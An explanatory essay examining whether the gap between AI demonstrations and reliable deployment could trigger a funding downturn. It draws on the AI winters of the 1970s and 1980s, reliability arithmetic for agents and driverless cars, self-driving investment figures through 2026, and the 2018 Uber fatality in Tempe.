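# Will the gap between AI demonstrations and deployed products cause a funding downturn?

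## The argument that unmet promises will end the funding

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have often worked in demonstrations years before anyone could sell them, trust them or leave them unattended. AI researchers have worried since at least 1984 that these delays will hurt the field's funding. They argue, roughly, that companies and laboratories use impressive demonstrations to raise money for a product, deliver it late or never, and lose the confidence of funders, who then stop funding AI of every kind. Self-driving cars are the usual example, and others are software that reads medical scans and digital assistants that carry out tasks online.

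A *demonstration* is a staged event, a score on a standard test (a benchmark), or a supervised trial that shows what a system does under conditions its makers chose. *Deployment* is regular use by people who pay for the system or depend on it, under conditions its makers do not choose. The *demonstration gap* is the difference between what a system does in demonstrations and what it does reliably in deployment. *Reliability* is how often the system completes its task correctly over many attempts.

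Much of the gap comes from *edge cases*, rare situations that a system handles badly, such as a traffic sign half hidden by a branch. Engineers call the full range of these situations the *long tail*. Suppose that 10,000 kinds of edge case each occur once in ten million miles of driving. A car then meets one every thousand miles on average, and a team that fixes a hundred kinds prevents only 1% of these encounters. Companies can work around the long tail by limiting the *operating domain*, the places, speeds, weather and tasks within which the system may work. They can also keep a *human fallback*, a person who checks the system or takes over from it, such as a safety driver, a remote assistant, a radiologist or a code reviewer. Rare situations also cause problems for *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software or websites. An organisation may try an agent in a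 *pilot*, a limited trial before it decides whether to deploy.

A *funding downturn* is a sustained fall in the money that goes into AI. A fall in share prices, such as the one in late 2026, can lead to a funding downturn but is not one by itself. An *AI winter* is a funding downturn across AI research and business that lasts for years, as in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares the 1980s boom with the present one and lists signs of a winter, which include vanishing research money, cancelled pilots, and grant proposals that use phrases like "decision support" instead of "AI".

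### Where the money comes from

AI funding comes from five main sources, which react to bad news differently. Governments give grants and contracts, largely for research, and a single critical review can lower a whole field's budget. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies that often have no profits, so they are paying for a promise. Established companies spend their own profits. The *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud computing companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, can use profits to fund much of their *capital expenditure* (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips). They can keep spending after a disappointment as long as their other businesses earn enough.

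Lenders are less patient, since a borrower owes interest on schedule whether or not the product works. Debt matters most to the *neoclouds*, newer companies that rent out AI computing capacity and usually build it with borrowed money. Companies can also raise money by issuing new shares, but this becomes expensive once the share price has dropped. Some suppliers invest in or lend to their own customers, an arrangement called *circular financing*, which can spread financial trouble from one company to another. Corporate investment alone exceeded $252 billion in 2024, according to the Stanford AI Index figure that Senator cites.

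### Marcus, Mitchell and a warning from 1984

*Deep Learning*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), gives the modern form of the argument. It criticizes the method behind most of the AI progress of the 2010s, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large numbers of examples. Marcus's main complaint was that such networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and fail on inputs that differ more. In 1997 he had trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers. They gave correct answers for some new even numbers but failed on odd ones, returning 14 for 15. Twenty years later he saw the same weakness in much larger systems. When other researchers added irrelevant sentences to reading-comprehension passages, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus concluded that it was comparatively easy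 to make a system work in some limited set of circumstances, but quite difficult to guarantee that it would work in others.

Marcus turns from engineering to funding near the end of the paper, for about a page. He named another AI winter as one of the biggest risks of exaggeration, and recalled the one that followed the Lighthill report, a critical British review of 1973. He wrote that prominent people were again promising more automation than the systems could supply, and that executives who had invested heavily might be disappointed. Some already had reason to be, because chatbots had fallen short of the excitement of a couple of years before and Facebook had cut its assistant M down to a much smaller role. If driverless cars also disappointed, either by proving unsafe at scale or by never reaching full autonomy after many promises, the whole field might face a "sharp downturn, both in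 popularity and funding".

This claim is conditional, without a date or amount. Marcus also conceded that AI had vastly more practical applications in 2018 than in the 1970s, which weakens his parallel between the two periods, because a field with paying users still has revenue when a promise fails. Large language models have since done several of the things he cited as beyond machines, but the funding argument never depended on any one of those examples and can still be made without them.

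*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the same worry as part of a repeating cycle. An apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress and commercial success, and governments and companies invest heavily during what Mitchell calls an AI spring. Then progress stalls, and the enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up in an AI winter. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote just after 2020, the year by which *Business Insider* had expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road. She had also experienced an AI winter herself. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

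Mitchell illustrates the cycle with a warning that Drew McDermott of Yale University gave at a conference panel in 1984. McDermott imagined autonomous vehicles that "fail to roll", the collapse of every startup, and a backlash so broad that nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. In Mitchell's quotation, "[funding]" collapses, but in the transcript, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), it is the Strategic Computing Initiative, a single US military research programme. In McDermott's version a project fails and the money leaves afterwards, so the link between the two is open to question. He then said, in a passage Mitchell does not quote, that he did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely.

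The other panellists argued about this link. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the danger came from big business and that press coverage and public opinion were irrelevant. Large firms were staffing new AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups produced less than their employers expected, Schank said, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the complaints would affect government research funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointed people withdraw their support. He argued that a buyer who wrongly expected, for instance, every project to succeed or a finished system never to make mistakes would simply become better informed, provided that some fraction of the systems turned out to be useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, agreed. Practically all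 the computing projects he had reviewed for the US Navy had run into trouble, but the government had kept buying such systems because enough of them worked. He expected a shakeout among companies and steady government funding.

Mitchell dates the next winter to about five years after the panel. Events therefore came closer to Drew McDermott's worst case than he had thought likely, although the timing alone does not show that disappointment was the cause. Senator, looking back over the same history, describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding disappears. In realism, expectations fall slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as he thinks the internet eventually did. Disillusionment and realism both follow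 excessive promises, so Marcus needs some further reason to expect disillusionment.

### Four premises

The argument can be split into four claims, each of which a particular case can support or contradict.

- Persistence: the demonstration gap stays open past the dates that the builders promised.
- Notice: the people who supply the money see the gap and lower their expectations.
- Dependence: the money depended on that promise, and not on profits from other products, other uses of the same technology or a government's strategic aims.
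- Spillover: the loss of confidence spreads from the disappointing product to AI in general.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is only 24%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why strong evidence for persistence, the focus of most of the technical writing, does little to establish the conclusion by itself.

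Customers and investors may not notice an unmet promise if a company hides its human fallback, because they credit the software with work that people are doing. In Ohlander's account of the Navy, funding did not depend on the unmet promise, because successes elsewhere sustained the budget. Spillover to other AI work is hard to measure because researchers rename their projects. If a laboratory drops "AI" from its proposals and keeps its grant, funding labelled as AI falls even though the laboratory has lost no money. A downturn can also have other causes, such as higher interest rates or more data centres than customers want, so a fall in funding does not by itself confirm the argument. Stronger evidence would be a fall that begins with a broken promise and then reaches unrelated AI work.

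### Why one success proves little

Persistence is the best supported of the four premises, and some of that support is arithmetic. If an audience sees a system succeed in a single attempt at a task, that result rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a system that works one time in twenty would still produce it 5% of the time. Ten successes in ten attempts rule out rates below about 74%, so the system could still fail roughly one time in four. The audience also seldom knows how many attempts came before the one it saw. A system with a 70% success rate will succeed at least once in five tries 99.8% of the time, but in all five only 17% of the time.

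*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on agents. It gave 19 models 467 tasks that involve repairing and completing requests to web services, and ran each task five times. The models scored between 85% and 92% when one successful run was enough, but between 42% and 86% when all five runs had to succeed. A customer whose agent sends payments or deletes records needs the stricter count, because a failed attempt may already have done damage.

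In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Mary Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, argued that demonstrations "should not be a substitute for testing". She used NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness. At level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 7 it has worked in a realistic one. US government auditors also expect a level 7 prototype to be in its final form. Cummings put driverless cars at level 6. They had given impressive demonstrations in places like Arizona and California, but they still could not work reliably in rain, in snow, under a low sun or on roads with faded markings, and the industry was still changing their sensors.

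Companies that present a level 6 technology as level 7 face higher costs later. Cummings reports that US auditors studied military programmes that had made this mistake and found that 60% of the cost growth came after production began. She then wonders whether the driverless-car industry could withstand cost growth of 60% or more, but the auditors' figure, as she gives it, is the share of the overruns that came late, not their size. Her warning that the costs come late still holds. Cummings also feared that a backlash against oversold systems might bring on another AI winter, which connects the engineering argument to the funding one. Her broader claim, that machine learning fundamentally lacks the kind of reasoning that safety-critical work demands, is a prediction about the technology, and the case for testing does not depend on it.

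Another reason for caution, Mitchell adds, is that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area tend to assume the whole field has advanced by that much. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

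Longer tasks are more likely to fail. If a task has *n* steps and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting every step right is *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is 99% reliable per step will finish a ten-step demonstration about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step job only about 37% of the time. To finish the longer job 90% of the time, it must be about 99.9% reliable per step, which means making a tenth as many errors. Each further tenfold increase in length requires another tenfold cut in errors.

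Steps in real tasks are not independent, which sometimes helps the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat *pⁿ* only as a baseline, because an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. In their example, which uses invented numbers, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. With no repair, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of catching and fixing the error, the figure rises to about 60%, even though it makes new mistakes at the same rate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from three areas where agents are already in use, finding that long tasks fail more because a first error goes uncaught than because errors are frequent.

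Agents have been poor at catching errors. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using an AI model to annotate each run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because all 95 runs failed, these figures cannot show how often agents recover from errors.

Errors can also share a cause, and then they tend to occur in the same runs. In the extreme case, where a single fault such as an expired password ruins every step at once, an agent with 99% success per step finishes 99% of its tasks at any length. Wan and colleagues found a result between this extreme and independent errors. Their best model on chains of 20 subtasks passed 94.9% of the subtasks when tested on each one separately. If errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of full chains, but it passed 72.7%.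 Part of this difference arose because the grading did not check every intermediate step of a chain, so shared causes explain only some of it.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern: as tasks lengthen, reliability falls faster than independence would predict. The paper attributes this to a positive correlation between errors at different steps, but correlation by itself should raise reliability on long tasks, for the reason just given. A faster decline more likely means that the error rate climbs during a run. Some evidence for this comes from a coding agent, cited by Wang and colleagues, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks would also produce some of that difference, because they cause both the first failure and the next. The formula is still a useful warning against extrapolating from short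 demonstrations, but it is a bad forecast for any particular agent.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Driving poses a different difficulty because the failures that matter most are very rare. Let *f* be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is (1 − *f*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives about 3/*N*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *N* miles without a fatal crash, then, one can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*N* per mile.

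*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to autonomous cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars had by then covered about 1.3 million miles with no deaths. By the same formula, that record was compatible with a death rate about 200 times the human one.

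The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injury rates are more practical to test because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. All these estimates also assume that the car does not change during testing. Cummings points out that a new laser sensor requires engineers to recalibrate and retrain the software that depends on it, after which the old miles are weaker evidence about the new car.

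In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a safety researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. The researcher argued that no company would build a car without first gathering other grounds for confidence, and that road miles should be added to those grounds. The researcher accepted that strong safety claims would still be hard to prove.

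Companies can still sell something in the meantime. Cummings herself saw good uses for slow shuttles in protected environments, and for software that sorts medical images for a doctor to read. But the arithmetic makes early dates for unsupervised operation hard to justify, and an investor who had worked through it in 2016 would have expected a long wait. Working around the gap also costs money, because a narrow operating domain limits the number of customers and a human fallback adds wages. A product can therefore work as intended and still disappoint its investors.

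## Expert systems and the funding cuts of the late 1980s

Two government reviews led to the first large cuts in AI funding. In 1964 the US National Research Council set up a committee, ALPAC, to examine the slow progress of machine translation. In 1966 it reported that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the government had spent about $20 million on the work and ended all its support that year. The British review of 1973, by the mathematician James Lighthill, covered the whole of AI. Lighthill argued that programs which solved toy problems would be too slow to solve real ones, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. A program with ten options at each step faces a hundred possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten. The British government then stopped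 funding AI research at all but a few universities. The American cut affected only translation, the one subject ALPAC had examined, while the British cut also affected researchers whose own projects had not failed.

DARPA cancelled its follow-on work in speech recognition in the mid-1970s, after five years of research had produced no machine that could understand speech at close to normal speed. But membership of the main American AI interest group nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, and the historian Thomas Haigh has used this growth to argue that the 1970s had no general AI winter. By the end of the decade, researchers also had expert systems to sell.

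### Rules taken from specialists

An *expert system* is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. It has a *knowledge base*, which contains facts and if-then rules that programmers have collected by interviewing specialists, and an *inference engine*, which works out which rules apply to a case and combines their conclusions. A simplified rule for identifying bacteria might be:

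*If the bacteria are round, grow in chains and keep a violet stain, then they are probably streptococci.*

In *forward chaining*, the engine starts with the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In *backward chaining*, it starts with a possible conclusion, such as that the bacteria are streptococci, finds the rules that would establish it, and looks for the facts those rules need.

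Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who led much of the early work, held that a system's success depended mainly on how much good knowledge it contained. The engine mattered less, and programmers could reuse it with new rules. His group removed the medical rules from one system and sold the rest as a "shell" for other fields. Investors could therefore hope for a general product, even though each working system was narrow.

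### XCON worked and MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, built its machines to order from large numbers of compatible parts. Its technicians made mistakes, and the company had to supply missing parts to customers for free. Digital first tried to write a conventional program for the job and failed, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose program, R1, became known as XCON. According to McDermott's *R1* (1981), the program checked a customer's order, added or replaced parts as needed, and drew diagrams showing how to arrange the 90 or so components. Digital's factories began using it regularly in January 1980.

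By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy. Estimates of its value differ. Middlesex University gives savings of $25 million a year, and Roland and Shiman report a company estimate of $40 million a year. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury et al., 2022) gives $40 million as the extra revenue over nearly four years. Even the lowest estimate is about $10 million a year, from a program that began with roughly 750 rules.

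MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind blood infections and recommended antibiotics and doses. Toosi and colleagues write that it used about 600 rules, matched human specialists and did significantly better than junior doctors. According to Roland and Shiman, the first 475 rules took twenty person-years, or about two rules per person-month. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

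Differences in ownership and in the harm errors could do, rather than in accuracy, explain why XCON was deployed and MYCIN was not. At 95% to 98% accuracy, XCON would have got between 1,600 and 4,000 of its 80,000 orders wrong, but a technician could correct a bad parts list before it did much harm. A bad prescription from MYCIN could kill a patient, so a doctor would have had to enter the patient's symptoms and test results and then check every recommendation, which would have saved little time. Unlike MYCIN, XCON also had an owner that controlled the work it was used for. Digital owned the orders, the parts catalogue and the factory, kept the savings, and could reorganise the work around the program and pay people to maintain it.

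### The cost of more rules

Digital could not simply run XCON as the university had delivered it, and had to train its own staff to correct and extend the program's rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen changed rules every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was already writing a successor in a new language meant to be easier to maintain.

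Expert systems become harder to maintain as they grow, partly because possible conflicts multiply faster than rules. A new rule may contradict an old one, or may fire in a situation its author did not have in mind. Among *n* rules, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could conflict. XCON grew about eightfold, from 750 rules to 6,200, which raised the number of pairs nearly seventyfold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but the people maintaining the system have to know which ones do.

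Expert systems were also *brittle*, meaning they failed badly on cases their rules did not cover. MYCIN's rules were about infections, so it would look for a bacterium even if a patient's fever had some other cause. A human specialist usually notices when a case is outside their field, but an expert system can do so only if someone has written rules for it.

These systems also did not learn from use. XCON could process 80,000 orders and still not improve unless a person found an error, worked out the right answer and wrote a new rule. Rare cases were especially expensive, because each needed its own repair and every repair added to the rules that the next one might break. Digital could afford this upkeep for a job worth millions of dollars a year. A company with a less valuable problem might build an impressive prototype in a few months and then find that maintaining it cost more than employing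 the specialist.

### Strategic Computing and its driverless vehicle

DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to a large Japanese computing project. *Computer technology*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort to advance machine intelligence. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for general research, so he built the case around three military systems: an electronic assistant for air force pilots, planning software for the navy, and a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the army. The programme was to raise the annual AI budget of DARPA's computing office from $14 million to $44 million.

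Expert systems were central to the plan. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules, and DARPA wanted systems with 30,000, built from general shells that could work with knowledge from any field. It chose two small Californian companies that Feigenbaum had helped to found, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop the shells. Teknowledge had no comparable product on the market yet. Its shell arrived late, lacked many of the promised abilities and found no market, and the company went back to consulting.

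The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the programme's public showpiece. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA wanted it to travel more than thirty miles in a single trip at almost forty miles (64 km) per hour. This would need a computer at least 250 times faster than the usual machines of the time. Clinton Kelly, the official in charge, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and added about 20%. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle, a ten-foot-high white fibreglass box on eight wheels with a video camera at the front.

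In May 1985 the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of road near Denver in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km per hour, a slow walking pace. The rules let it drive up to a quarter of the way without its camera, and it used the camera for 870 metres. Six months later it passed a harder test with a sharp bend and a junction, although it often behaved erratically. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country, around gullies and bushes, on a route its own software had chosen. That November it averaged 14 km per hour on a road and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km per hour. Its top speed, 20 km per hour, was still less than a third of the original goal.

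The vehicle's main difficulty was finding the road. Roland and Shiman describe a vision system whose results changed with the light from month to month, and even from one test to the next. Mud tracked onto the road by other vehicles confused it, as did shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, and polished pebbles glittering under a low autumn sun. The engineers had expected to write only one road-following program. The first sometimes computed that the road folded back under itself, the second worked only on flat ground, and the third handled hills but not curves. The fourth handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

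The demonstrations made this worse. DARPA added more of them and invited the press. Martin Marietta could not risk a public failure, so it chose safe components and tuned them to the next test. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but could not be tested in a car park. Before one demonstration the team ran more than 400 tests in two months, and outside researchers who were supposed to try new methods on the vehicle could rarely get access to it.

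A review panel visited on 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best performance. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them wanted it. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The army had never asked for a robotic vehicle, and one officer objected that this one was an easy target because it was huge, slow and white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

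The navy's planning software did much better. It used expert systems too, but naval staff tried out each prototype and asked for changes. By 1987 they used it routinely, and it had cut some planning work from 15 hours to 90 minutes. The pilot's assistant had mixed results. In March 1988 it handled a simulated flight successfully but took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flying. It never reached service, despite the air force's strong support.

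### What the vehicle's failure did to the budget

Drew McDermott's 1984 worst-case scenario began with autonomous vehicles that failed to roll. The real vehicle did roll, though not well, and DARPA cancelled it in 1988, the year Strategic Computing had its largest annual budget, $132 million. Congress had done most of the earlier damage to the programme while trying to reduce the federal deficit. In early 1986 the programme's expected budget for that year fell from $142 million to about $104 million in usable funds. Disappointment with AI can hardly explain this cut, which fell mostly on hardware. Within DARPA's computing office, the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, while the budget for new computer designs dropped by more than a third.

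The later cuts fit the argument better. In late 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took charge of the computing office. By 1989 he had cut its spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million. He ended DARPA's support for the two shell companies once their contracts ran out. He wanted more money for parallel computers, which were improving quickly. According to Roland and Shiman, researchers had to stand at the far end of a hotel dining hall and justify their funding in fifteen minutes or less.

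Schwartz judged AI as a whole, so this was spillover, but the vehicle had little to do with it. He believed that AI had no general principles and that expert systems succeeded through clever specialised programming. More money would not supply the missing ideas, he said, any more than harder rowing would get a galley to the moon. But he increased the budget for speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests of progress. DARPA also gave more money to Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's driverless van, though it cancelled the other self-driving project. Some later self-driving projects grew out of Navlab. Schwartz's superiors restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

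The name "artificial intelligence" suffered more lasting harm. An internal plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing moved machine intelligence under the heading "software". Toosi and colleagues report that researchers began calling their work "informatics" or "analytics". Such renaming makes spillover hard to measure.

### The Lisp machine crash

The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran poorly on many ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed for it. By then, Sun Microsystems and other manufacturers offered general-purpose workstations that could run the same software for less money, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars lost most of its business in roughly a year.

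Lisp machine makers lost customers to ordinary competition. Their machines worked as promised, but cheaper workstations could do the same job. Buyers would have given up the software as well as the hardware if the problem had been a gap between demonstrations and products. If price had been the only problem, companies that sold AI software for the new workstations should have prospered, since their customers no longer needed a special computer.

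Roland and Shiman attribute the decline of the commercial market partly to the new workstations and partly to start-ups, including Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, that could not deliver products as fast as their venture investors expected. *Artificial Intelligence*, a trade article from 1994, reports that the term "artificial intelligence" once "worked magic" with investors but became a liability because software containing AI still failed to meet customers' needs, budgets and deadlines. The article also mentions the sale of Lucid, which had supplied Lisp for ordinary workstations. Lucid's troubles are weaker evidence than they seem, because it had also spent heavily on tools for another programming language. Still, competition explains most of the hardware crash, and disappointment explains much of the software companies' later decline. Because the two happened so close together, it was easy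 to mistake the hardware crash for proof that AI had failed.

### Hendler's explanation

*Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), by the computer scientist James Hendler, gives a different history, which *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises as three conditions that coincided in the 1980s. First, the US government had cut funding for AI research in the 1970s, and the effects took five to ten years to appear because projects with approved funding continued. Second, AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to subjects where they had made less progress. Third, the hardware needed for AI had rapidly become cheaper, which upset the existing order in research.

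DARPA's spending on AI was growing fast in the mid-1980s, when the delayed effects of earlier cuts that Hendler described should have been at their worst. Those cuts could still have been doing harm, because funding can recover faster than the number of trained researchers. One observer thought that Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research at the time, was in danger of having "more money than scientists". A shortage of researchers would help to explain why so large a programme had to rely on two start-ups, and perhaps also why Schwartz saw so few new ideas. If so, the cuts of the 1970s helped to cause the disappointments of the 1980s.

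There is also good evidence that AI researchers disowned expert systems. Schwartz complained that these systems were only clever programming, which meant that AI got little credit for XCON, however much it saved. When a field stops counting its successes, it will look worse to funders than it is. Researchers had some reason to disown expert systems, since they learned little about vision or language from XCON's rules about computer parts, but doing so left them defending the projects that had not yet worked.

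Hendler's account still includes broken promises. To explain the cuts of the 1970s, he quotes Lighthill's complaint that AI's discoveries had not had the major impact that researchers had promised. This places the disappointment a decade earlier and adds a delay before its full effects. The delay matters for testing the argument, because a funder's decision may do its worst damage years later, when people are likely to blame the damage on whatever has just failed.

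### A handful of payers

Only a few organisations paid for all this, which is one reason funding could fall so quickly. DARPA was by far the most important funder of research. In the late 1960s most of its AI money went to Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and twenty years later one office director could still cut the agency's AI budget by a third in two years. The decisive objections came from an official who controlled the budget and had doubts of his own. Commercial disappointment added to the pressure, as Roger Schank had feared, but he had expected company presidents to bring on the cuts by complaining to the Pentagon.

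Private money was more plentiful but hardly more secure. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, most of it on their own AI departments, which a manager could close without a public announcement. Venture funds supported the start-ups, few of which had a second product to rely on. A single funder could also support several parts of the industry at once. DARPA hired Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build shells, bought computers for researchers, and approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to put a Lisp processor on a single chip. Digital, by contrast, paid for XCON because the program made its computers cheaper to build, so it could keep paying whatever investors thought of AI.

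## Self-driving companies that closed before delivering

The contraction of the self-driving industry between about 2018 and 2024 is a more direct test of the argument than the 1980s. Companies promised to deliver by specific dates, outside investors funded the companies, and annual investment then fell by more than three quarters in two years.

Engineers grade automated driving by levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away in some conditions but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within the areas and conditions it was designed for. Most of the investment went into Level 4, and the usual plan was to run *robotaxis*, driverless cars that carry paying passengers.

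| Company | Date of promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan | August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 |
| BMW, with Intel and Mobileye | July 2016 | Fully automated driving in series production by 2021 |
| Ford | August 2016 | A high-volume car without steering wheel or pedals, carrying passengers in 2021 |
| Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years |
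| General Motors (GM) | November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 |

None of these companies met its date. GM came closest when its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco in June 2022, about two and a half years late. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) cites Allyn-Feuer's published 2016 prediction that the long tail would keep Level 4 cars off the market in 2021. The example comes from a list of successful forecasts that Allyn-Feuer chose.

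Investors kept funding self-driving companies anyway. Ford committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017. SoftBank and Honda bought stakes in Cruise in 2018, and Cruise raised another $1.15 billion in May 2019, according to The Robot Report's *20 largest robotics investments during 1st half of 2019* (2019). Two months later, Cruise gave up its 2019 launch date.

### Investment from 2019 to 2026

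F-Prime, a venture capital firm that invests in robotics, publishes yearly figures for investment in self-driving companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel. The figures for 2019 and 2020 are from its *State of Robotics* (2024), and later figures are from its *State of Robotics 2021-2025* (2026).

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment ($ billion) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 1.3 |

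Investment peaked in 2021, when several of the promises fell due, so missed dates did not drive investors away immediately. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, accounted for most of the apparent recovery in 2024. It raised $5.6 billion that year, while all other companies raised $2.8 billion. Waymo had also raised $2.5 billion in 2021. Without those two rounds, the series falls 82%, from $7.2 billion in 2021 to $1.3 billion in 2025. (Another F-Prime slide gives $0.9 billion for 2025.) The series omits China and, because it counts funding rounds, much of what large companies spend on their own projects.

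Then in early 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round, more than the whole industry had raised in any year of the series. Vidal and Gupta (2026), who use a broader definition that includes suppliers and unmanned boats, counted $23.3 billion of private equity investment between January and late April, more than in any full year since at least 2017. Waymo accounts for over two thirds of that total. Funding for the industry as a whole fell and then recovered, but most of the companies that closed during the downturn could not benefit from the recovery.

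### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's software, with one human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

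| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
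| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, but each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, which it needed to predict where she was going. It therefore treated her as stationary, or as traffic moving along the neighbouring lane, while she walked steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

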